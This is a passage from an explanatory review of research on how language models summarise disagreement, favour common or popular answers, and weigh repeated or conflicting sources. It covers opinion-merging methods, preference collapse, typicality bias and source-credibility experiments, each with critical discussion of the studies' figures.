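The set 1, 1, 1 differs from each critic's verdicts once, so its total is 3. Each critic's own set differs from each of the other two critics' sets twice, for a total of 4. A set with only one good aspect has a total of 5, and one with none has 6. The formula therefore picks 1, 1, 1, a merged verdict with no faults, even though every critic found one.

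This is the majority verdict on each aspect, and the formula will always produce it unless there is a tie. The total distance is a sum over aspects, so each aspect can be settled separately. Calling the plot good or bad adds one point to the distance for every critic who disagreed, so the verdict that more critics gave always adds less. If critics give scores between 0 and 1 instead, the formula gives "good" whenever the average is above one half.

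Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to collapsing disagreement through majority voting. That description fits belief merging in general, which can include rules linking one verdict to another. Suppose a film counted as a success only if its plot and performances were both good. A majority of critics might like the plot and a different majority the performances, while most judged the film a failure. The formula would then have to overrule one of these three majorities. It could also minimise the largest distance to any critic instead of the total. If four critics liked both the plot and the performances and one disliked both, that version would rate one aspect good and the other bad, giving the lone dissenter as much influence as the other four together.

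The proposed procedure for film reviews adds up the distances and has no rules linking the aspects, so it amounts to a majority vote on each aspect. A film whose acting 51% of critics liked gets the same verdict on acting as one whose acting every critic liked. An exact tie produces a value of 0.5, but the instructions for turning verdicts into sentences cover only 0 and 1.

AccSynth nevertheless did well in some tests. A language model graded the summaries out of ten on how clearly they showed disagreement between reviewers. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.18 when it had to merge the reviews as it wrote, and 6.42 with AccSynth. Some of that improvement is probably because the small model sometimes produced computer code instead of a summary when it received all the reviews. GPT-5 could handle all the reviews, and its score fell from 6.66 to 5.13 with AccSynth.

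The contrasts in the summaries are often between aspects of a film rather than between critics. For the film *The Words*, one AccSynth summary praises the performances and visuals and criticises the plot and pacing. A reader can't tell whether any critic disliked the performances. The grader may have given credit for such contrasts when it was supposed to look for contrasts between critics. A simple change would be to skip the merging and pass on the count for each aspect, so that the writer could say that 60 of 94 critics praised the acting.

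### Letting dissenters criticise the draft

Another approach is to show people the summary of their opinions and let them object. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

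1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated election to choose which to show.
4. The members rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
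5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

The experiments, published in *Science*, involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, and members preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms professionals. A separate panel of 155 people rated the system's statements as better at capturing the group's majority view, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority view didn't differ significantly between the system and the mediators.

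Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements weighted the larger and smaller sides in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the smaller side more than its proportional weight. This may be because the people who disagreed with the first draft had the most to criticise. In three rounds of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time, so the extra weight did not make it less popular overall.

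At the same time, support for the majority position rose after these discussions. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way. Tessler and colleagues concluded that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts. Dissenters may have found the majority's reasons convincing, or found it hard to keep disagreeing with a well-written statement of what "the group" thinks.

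The groups' small size probably helped. One dissenter among five people is a fifth of the group and can comment on the draft like everyone else. In a consultation with 10,000 comments, a council could invite every resident to criticise the summary, but a model would then have to summarise the criticisms.

### Illusions of consensus

Some critics object to aiming for a statement that everyone can accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its goal. The paper also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, target and way of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for.

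Tessler, Evans and colleagues have a partial reply to Volpe. The Habermas machine counts predicted votes in a separate step, so its designers can see the rule and change it, for example to give minorities more weight. Work on an earlier version compared a rule that weighed everyone's preferences equally with one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. A visible rule makes it easier to argue about fairness, but someone still has to choose it. Any such rule also still picks the statement that people will object to least, which leaves Volpe's objection unanswered.

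In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) makes a related criticism of Polis, a platform that governments and civic groups use to consult large numbers of people. Participants submit comments of up to 140 characters, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass, but nobody can reply. Polis groups participants who voted alike and labels the comments with the most agreement in each group "consensus comments." The leader of a Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one try, partly because he saw no connection in meaning between its consensus comments. He believed that real consensus requires people to talk to each other in person.

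Polis does not use language models for this, but its developers have experimented with them. In 2023 they gave Anthropic's Claude material from an earlier consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve the area. Claude summarised the residents' comments, then used its summaries to write new comments that were likely to win wide agreement. It produced six, including one calling for continued investment in infrastructure and another ending, "Our differences make us stronger." Connor argues that statements this general create "illusions of consensus," because people can agree with them without agreeing on anything the local government should do.

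The residents' own most popular comments were much more specific. Residents wanted the city to consider the effect of new developments on traffic (656 agreed and 20 disagreed), and officials with connections to a project to abstain from voting on it (509 to 23). In another popular comment, a resident complained that developers who stood to profit had too much influence. Claude's statements mentioned none of these conflicts and were mostly about what "we" as a community should do, whereas the residents had asked the authorities to act.

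This comparison is harsh on Claude in some ways. Connor matched six generated statements against the ten most popular of 896 comments, and Claude worked from summaries that already left out the names of streets and companies. The model is also more than three years old. The developers never asked the residents to judge Claude's statements, so nobody knows whether the residents would have agreed with them. Connor tried to contact the team behind Polis and got no response. But the team had proposed that participants vote on such statements, and it opposes replacing human participation with language models.

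Voting alone would be a weak safeguard, because vague statements are easy to agree with. The Habermas machine is somewhat better evidence that a statement can win support without being empty, since the outside panel rated its statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. In Bowling Green, Claude's statements left out even a majority view, the traffic comment, although about 97% of the residents who took a side on it agreed with it.

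## Why a model leans towards the most common answer

A model can lean towards a common answer before it reads any comments, because some names and claims appeared far more often than others in its training text. Preference training may then have pushed it towards familiar wording, and the software that turns its probabilities into words may discard less likely options. Both steps can exaggerate the lean from the training text, so a view that made up 60% of the text may end up in nearly every answer.

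### Exposure in the training text

Training a model to predict the next fragment of text does not by itself exaggerate how common a view is, because the average penalty for wrong predictions is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that 60% of the texts about streets like the council's are in favour of closure, 30% are against it and 10% express concern about ambulances. A model that had learned those texts perfectly, and drew its answers at random from its probabilities, would produce an answer in favour of closure 60% of the time. Its answers would accurately reflect the texts, though not necessarily what people think.

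Few developers publish their training text, so it is hard to check how closely a model's answers follow it. The OLMo models are an exception. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that these models learned from. They then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two items was more popular, and combined each model's replies into a ranking. The correlation between ranking and counts was 0.795 for the larger model and 0.737 for the smaller one, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

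Those figures partly reflect the choice of items. From 5,000 of each type, the researchers kept the 200 that appeared least often and the 200 most often, so a model could do well just by telling famous items from obscure ones. The larger model's correlation was 0.509 among the frequent items alone and 0.308 among the rare ones. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure shapes the models' judgements more than real-world popularity does. That conclusion is harder to establish, because the counts had a correlation of 0.755 with Wikipedia page visits, and the researchers don't report how well the models' rankings matched those visits.

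Familiarity is a reasonable guide to which of two things is more popular, but it becomes a problem when the question is about something other than popularity.

### Famous wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, looked for that problem with a test called PopMCQ. It has 12,210 four-option factual questions, each in six versions that differ in how famous the wrong options are. The researchers measured fame by Wikipedia page visits. They tested 22 openly available models, all small by current standards.

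| Version | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | three chosen at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | the three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | three of decreasing fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | the most famous, plus two of medium fame | 40.1% |
| Reverse | three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% |
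| None of the above | the most famous, plus two of the least famous ("None of the above" is right) | 14.5% |

Average accuracy rose slightly in the popular trap, which suggests that famous names don't reliably mislead these models. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, rose from 29.3% to 33.6% on one set of questions. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names can be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. In the direct contest, however, accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

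Larger commercial models did lose accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts. OpenAI's o1-mini dropped from 70.1% in the baseline to 64.5%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Drops of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are the study's best evidence that fame can lead a model to a wrong answer. Oddly, the weaker models did not lose accuracy, perhaps because they were guessing more often and had fewer right answers to lose. All three companies have since released better models, which may behave differently.

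The study's headline result is a different number, the correlation between answering correctly and the fame of the chosen option, which averaged −0.88 in the trap. This is little evidence of bias, because the design guarantees a strongly negative correlation. The right answer in the trap is always the least famous of the four, so even a model that chose at random would get one. On questions that models had already answered correctly without options, 99.8% of the mistakes went to a name more famous than the right one, but this also means little because hardly any other kind of mistake was possible.

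The researchers also point out that 29% of the mistakes in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. But average accuracy was almost the same in both versions, so about as many answers must have changed in the other direction.

Knowing which wrong options the models chose would be more informative. On the largest set of questions, Falcon-7B got 72.6% wrong in the trap, and 70.3% of its answers reportedly went to the two most famous options, compared with about 48% if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. But the measure may have counted nearly every wrong option as famous, which would exaggerate the pull towards fame. The two most famous options took between 94% and 97% of the mistakes for all 22 models, and such similar results are unlikely from models that ranged from Phi-4, which answered 73.4% correctly, to some that did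 little better than chance.

In one summary of the results, models given the last version chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each of the two obscure names. Fame seems to have made a name more likely to be chosen, but much of the failure was that models tended not to reject all the names.

### Correcting for fame

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias, which works on the probabilities that a model gives to the four options:

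1. Using a small set of questions with known answers, the researchers fit a formula that predicts how much more famous the model's choice is than the right answer. For a new question, the prediction is *b*, the estimated strength of the bias.
2. Each option gets a weight of 1 − *b* × (its fame ÷ the fame of the most famous option).
3. The method multiplies each option's probability by its weight, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.
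4. It moves all four probabilities closer to 25%, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which option comes first.

In the researchers' worked example, the model gives 40% to option A, a wrong answer with a fame score of 0.92, and 20% to option C, the right answer, with a fame score of 0.35. If *b* is 0.732, A's weight is 0.268 and C's is 0.722. Multiplying each percentage by its weight gives 0.107 for A and 0.144 for C. The other two options get 0.131 and 0.102, so C ranks first.

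PopDebias raised average accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. But the right answer there is always the least famous option, which PopDebias gives the largest weight, so the correction can only help. A rule that always picked the least famous option would score 100% without using the question.

The reverse version is meant to show that PopDebias does no harm when the most famous answer is right. Accuracy there rose from 43.3% to 45.8%, which should be impossible, because the correction gives the most famous option the smallest weight and so can never move it into first place if it was not there already. Many of these questions were probably not really reversed, since the researchers used random wrong options where they could not find three less famous ones. The baseline gain, from 42.5% to 49.6%, is more realistic, although the right answers in these question sets also tend to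 be obscure.

This correction would be hard to apply to synthesised answers, which rarely involve four options with known fame scores. It also needs the model's probabilities, which most commercial services do not provide. Warning the model in the prompt that popular options might be wrong is easier, but it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by only 2.8 points and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 4.2.

### Preference collapse

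Preference training can turn a modest lean into a strong one. In its standard form, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model that predicts raters' choices gives each possible answer *y* a score, or reward, *r(y)*. Training then balances two aims, earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. A number called β sets how much closeness matters. The ideal result of this balancing act is

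new probability of *y* ∝ original probability of *y* × e^(*r(y)*/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to", so one still has to rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, first consider what would happen without the second aim. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first has a slightly higher reward. A model that only maximises reward will give the first answer every time.

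Staying close to the original model prevents that, but it carries over the original model's lean. When β is 1, the trained model's share for each answer is proportional to the original model's share multiplied by the share of raters who prefer that answer. Suppose that raters prefer a closure answer to an opposition answer by 60% to 40%, and that the original model favoured closure by 80% to 20%. The products are 0.48 and 0.08, so the trained model chooses closure 86% of the time. If the original model had favoured opposition by 80% to 20%, the trained model would choose closure only 27% of the time, even though most raters preferred it. The lean a model learned from its training text can therefore outweigh the raters' preferences, even when the reward model captures those preferences perfectly.

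Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If the original model gives an answer almost no chance, the trained model will hardly ever produce it, however many raters like it. In two small models, they found that the original probabilities for a pair of answers were often close to 0% and 100%, and they note that length may be responsible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one. A 99-to-1 difference in probability between two texts may therefore have little to do with the opinions in them.

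Their remedy rewards variety instead of closeness to the original model, with the bonus set so that the model gives each answer as often as raters would prefer it. The first version made one model produce gibberish, because meaningless strings also add variety. They then limited the bonus to text that was reasonably likely under the original model, and the mismatch with raters' preferences fell by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. Whether a close match is desirable depends on the question. For the council's street, it would resemble distributional pluralism, with the same problems for an officer who reads only one answer. On a question of fact, the model would give a wrong answer 49% of the time if 49% of raters preferred it.

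### A taste for typical text

Raters can also add a lean of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

*r(y)* = *u(y)* + α log *p(y)*

plus a noise term that makes no difference here. In this formula, *u(y)* is how good the answer really is, and *p(y)* is the probability that the original model gave it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text.

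Preference training multiplies *p(y)* by e^(*r(y)*/β). Substituting the new reward gives

*p(y)* × e^(*u(y)*/β) × e^((α/β) log *p(y)*)

The last factor is the same as *p(y)* raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the *p(y)* at the front gives

new probability of *y* ∝ *p(y)*^(1 + α/β) × e^(*u(y)*/β)

If several answers are equally good, the factor containing *u(y)* is the same for all of them and cancels out in the rescaling. This leaves the original distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. If there is no preference for typical text, α is 0, the power is 1 and the distribution stays the same. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 before rescaling.

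| Power | Closure | Opposition | Ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% |

With a power of 2, the amplification ratio relative to the training text is 1.3 for closure and about 0.2 for ambulances. An answer about ambulances could still become the most likely one if raters preferred it, but their preference would have to be stronger, because the answer starts out 36 times less likely than closure instead of six times.

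To test whether raters prefer more typical answers, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one original model to measure typicality and at 0.65 using another.

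Some of that preference may be deserved, because familiar wording is often clearer, even when two answers are equally correct. The estimates also don't give the power in a real system. With a β of 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tried, an α of 0.57 would imply a power of 6.7. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so this α and β can't be combined directly.

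Zhang and colleagues measured how much variety a family of models called Tülu 3 lost at each stage of training. They had the models continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, with 100% as the maximum. The score fell from 45.4% for the original model to 20.8% after training on example answers, then to 10.8% after preference training. Typicality bias in raters' comparisons cannot explain the first and larger fall, because that fall came before those comparisons could have affected the model. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) points to another possible cause, the conventional way of formatting prompts for chatbots.

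### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, the remedy named in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper, requires no retraining. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke will typically give the most typical joke, while the typical reply to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes.

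In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling increased measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. With the preference-trained Tülu model, it kept 66.8% of the original model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary request. People also rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 with an ordinary request and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. However, asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little. They helped more with poems, which averaged 1.90 for an ordinary request, 2.07 for a list and 2.39 for Verbalized Sampling.

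*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports an independent check on simple questions with many right answers. GPT-4o's first 100 replies covered 92.8% of the valid answers when the prompt simply asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Simply asking for all the answers may be enough to find less common ones.

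At best, Verbalized Sampling restores the proportions in the training text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with US states. Ordinary requests kept producing a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed states with probabilities, the average probabilities came close to how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of web text. That is a good result for a test of lost diversity, but states that people write about more will still come up more often. The researchers did not test the method on summaries of documents. If the council officer tried it, a probability of 10% beside the ambulance warning would not mean that 10% of residents had given it.

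### Always taking the likeliest wording

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software picks one, a process called decoding. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% will appear in those proportions over many answers. If it always picks the most likely option, every officer who asks will get an answer in favour of closure, although the model gave closure a probability of only 60%.

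Many systems use settings between these extremes. One is temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, which again turns 60/30/10 into about 78/20/2. Another setting, top-*p*, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities reach a chosen total and drops the rest. With a total of 90%, it would keep closure and opposition, which add up to exactly 90%, and drop ambulances.

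Decoding works on tokens, so it favours common wording, which may not express the most common view. Suppose that answers supporting closure begin in three different ways, each with a probability of 20%, while answers opposing it always begin in the same way, with a probability of 30%. Software that always picks the likeliest opening would then oppose closure every time, even though supporting answers have a combined probability of 60%. A summary can avoid this problem by mentioning every view. If the likeliest text begins "Residents disagree", choosing it will not hide the disagreement.

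There is another reason why a system might settle on one answer, which is that the most common answer is the best guess about a stranger. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove this for a model that earns a point whenever its answer matches the opinion of a randomly chosen person. If a share *pᵢ* of people hold opinion *i*, and the model gives that opinion with probability *qᵢ*, its expected score is

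*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + ... + *pₙqₙ*

The *q*s add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the *p*s and cannot exceed the largest of them. The model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common opinion. In the street example, it would score 60% by always supporting closure, but only 46% by answering in proportion (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Li, Li and Qiu suggest that such pressure makes models' opinions too uniform. This reasoning applies better to training that marks whole answers as right or wrong than to next-token training, which rewards accurate proportions.

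### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of survey respondents, which makes uniform answers a practical problem. Li, Li and Qiu compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models with people who took the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. They told each model to answer as a member of one of 395 groups, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree, and asked about abortion and unauthorised immigration. They then looked at the probability each model gave to each answer.

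On abortion, more than 95% of the real respondents chose the same answer in 40% of the groups, while GPT-4's answers were that uniform in 80% of the groups. On immigration, the figures were 30% for people and close to 100% for GPT-4. The true gap is probably wider, because the 6,475 respondents were split into 395 groups, an average of only 16 per group, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. Decoding cannot have caused the gap, since the researchers read GPT-4's probabilities before the software had chosen any words. The smallest Llama model was less uniform, with near-unanimous answers on abortion in only 30% of the groups.

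The models did not always give the real majority's answer, though. When GPT-4 received only a person's sex, or sex and race, its most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to choose. When it also received education and religion, this changed to allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer, and less than a quarter chose the second. The models exaggerated what they treated as typical of a group, which is a different error from exaggerating what most of its members think. The models are also old, and Li, Li and Qiu did not test any that reason at length before answering.

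### Sameness across models

If one model leans towards a common answer, asking another may not help. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

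In their best-known example, most models asked for a metaphor about time answered that time is a river. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*). The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, compared with 90.2% of the answers they collected from 43 of the earlier models. Across 12 topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original finding. Answers about time were among the least varied, so the river example overstates how uniform models' answers usually are.

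Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models repeat themselves but dispute how much the similarity scores prove. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the fairer comparison still shows some convergence.

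Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is a very old metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

They did find that different instructions could make the models' answers more varied. They tried five new ways of asking for metaphors, such as telling the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. With the most effective instructions, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled.

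## What a model does when its sources disagree

When the pages a model has fetched contradict one another, its answer may follow any of four cues: the number of sources on each side, how often the same text appears, each source's standing, and how closely each page matches the question. Suppose the council officer asks whether closing the street will delay ambulances. Seven websites reprint a press release in which the shopkeepers' association predicts long delays. The ambulance service predicts none on its own page. A blogger answers "Probably not" in a post headed "Will closing the street delay ambulances?" Repetition favours the press release, standing favours the ambulance service, and closeness to the question favours the blog post. The number of sources also favours the press release, but only if the seven copies count as separate sources.

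### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the first three cues with invented facts and sources, so that no model could know the answer from its training. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's profession. They attributed each table to a fictional government agency, newspaper, social media user or named individual, then asked 13 openly available models which of two answers was right.

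Their measure compares each model with itself. It is

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

where P is the probability that the model gives to answer A. If a model gives A 50% when the tables have no sources, and 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes any liking for the answer itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position, and averaged the results.

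All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Eleven favoured both government and newspapers over both individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Every model also leaned towards newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers, though nothing else in the tables indicated that these were more accurate.

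The researchers then set one government table against social media tables, in three versions. Two social media users could each have their own copy of the same table, both users could appear in the heading of a single table, or one user's table could appear twice. The results, averaged over the 13 models, show how far each version moved the preference from where it stood with one user and one table:

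| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| One social media user | starting point | 30.0 points |
| Two social media users | 6.2 points | 33.9 points |

Every model's preference for the government reversed in both versions that included a second copy of the table. Naming a second user without repeating the table left the government ahead. A second copy shifted the preference by roughly 28 to 30 points, and a second source by only 4 to 6. A careful reader would give more weight to the second source, because a second person might have checked the fact, while a second copy from the same person adds almost no evidence.

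Some models started with only a weak preference for government sources. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, favoured them over social media by only 3.4 points, which a 30-point shift easily reverses. The models also had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the tables gave them little other information. Real pages differ in wording, detail and plausibility, any of which might reduce the effect of repetition.

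### Counting text or counting sources

The second copy in that experiment added both words and a separate table, and either could have caused the shift. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the words the same and changed only how they were divided into records. They presented 160 words from one source as either one record or four. Splitting the passage raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points, depending on the model and the type of text. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. The direction stayed the same when the researchers matched the length and layout of the prompts, so the divisions themselves seem to matter. All four models were small, but retrieval software routinely cuts long pages into passages, which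 could give a long press release more influence than a short statement from the ambulance service.

Reworded copies of a single page can change a model's answer more often than different pages do. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and about nine web pages for each. On a sample of the questions, Naphade gave four models only material that opposed their initial answer, up to ten documents at a time. Different pages changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, while rewordings of a single page changed it in 70% to 77%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model Naphade describes in most detail, different pages were more effective when there were only one or two documents, but rewordings became more effective as the number grew. An OpenAI model wrote the rewordings, so part of their advantage may come from cleaner prose.

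The advantage shrank when the models started with one page on each side, which is closer to what the council officer would face if the search found both the press release and the ambulance service's page. In that setup, different pages kept more of their influence on Llama 3.1 70B than rewordings did. When given all the pages, the models agreed with the majority view about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that they followed the majority, since a model's initial view will often match the majority's.

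Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that the effect varies greatly between models. They showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. No report contradicted the claims, so this tests how models count agreement and not how they settle a dispute. The models accepted these shares of the false claims:

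| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that all reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

*Whose Facts Win?* also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that one source's repeated table was enough to sway it. Here, the model rejected every claim that one outlet repeated and accepted most of those that three outlets carried. The same model can respond mainly to repeated text in one task and to the number of outlets named in another. Acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for Phi-4 when the number of copies rose to ten.

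The three identical reports were less convincing when they carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News. Phi-4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 76% to 50%. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival outlets may itself look suspicious.

### Stronger models and search agents

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, treated identical copies much like a single report. Its acceptance rate was 64% with one report and 76% with identical copies, a difference that could be due to chance. It accepted every false claim when the copies were reworded. When told in a note that the three copies came from one story, it rejected every claim, including true ones, as if the note were a warning. The note should have returned acceptance to about 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before answering, but the researchers gave it the smallest reasoning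 allowance available.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handles medical evidence. In one case, about the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, the model saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial. When asked which of these two further papers came from an independent trial, it answered correctly all ten times. In separate conversations, the model saw only the main report and the later analysis, and was asked to assess the evidence. It marked the later analysis as independent support all five times.

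The same happened with an asthma drug and a treatment for kidney disease. In two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four in five answers to none, and the model still gave credit to the separate trial. Krishna and colleagues count each clinical topic as one case and use repeated answers only to check consistency, so this evidence comes from a handful of topics. It suggests that a model can have the information it needs to discount a source but not use it unless asked to.

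Products show the same problem. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, that had all passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to a single origin, so users got a correct answer with less confirmation than the links suggested.

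Asking a model what influenced its answer is a poor way to detect any of this. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of the questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from guessing.

### Making repetition count for less

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

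Retraining worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma 3 4B and trained it to answer as the original had done before any table appeared twice. The training minimised

0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of answer probabilities is from the first. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources. The second, which has four times the weight, penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

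Researchers trained one small model on newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with an added instruction to consider credibility. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. Against social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting.

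Deleting duplicates is harder on the web. Metales and colleagues built a detector that caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second test, which checks whether an article adds names, dates or figures to an earlier report, caught 81% to 91% of those rewrites. It caught only 17% of real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists who rework a press release usually add details. In a trial with false claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, showing Phi-4 only one report from each detected group cut the share of copied claims it accepted from roughly 60% to 9%.

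### Pages that match the question

A passage's relevance to the question can outweigh the signs of quality that people look for. Wan, Wallace and Klein introduced ConflictingQA in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). It is a collection of disputed questions with web passages arguing for yes and for no. They gave a model one passage from each side and recorded which side its answer took. A passage's win rate was the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it, counting each pair in both orders.

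The researchers then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral left the win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening line stating that the text was about the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which doesn't change the passage's relevance or argument.

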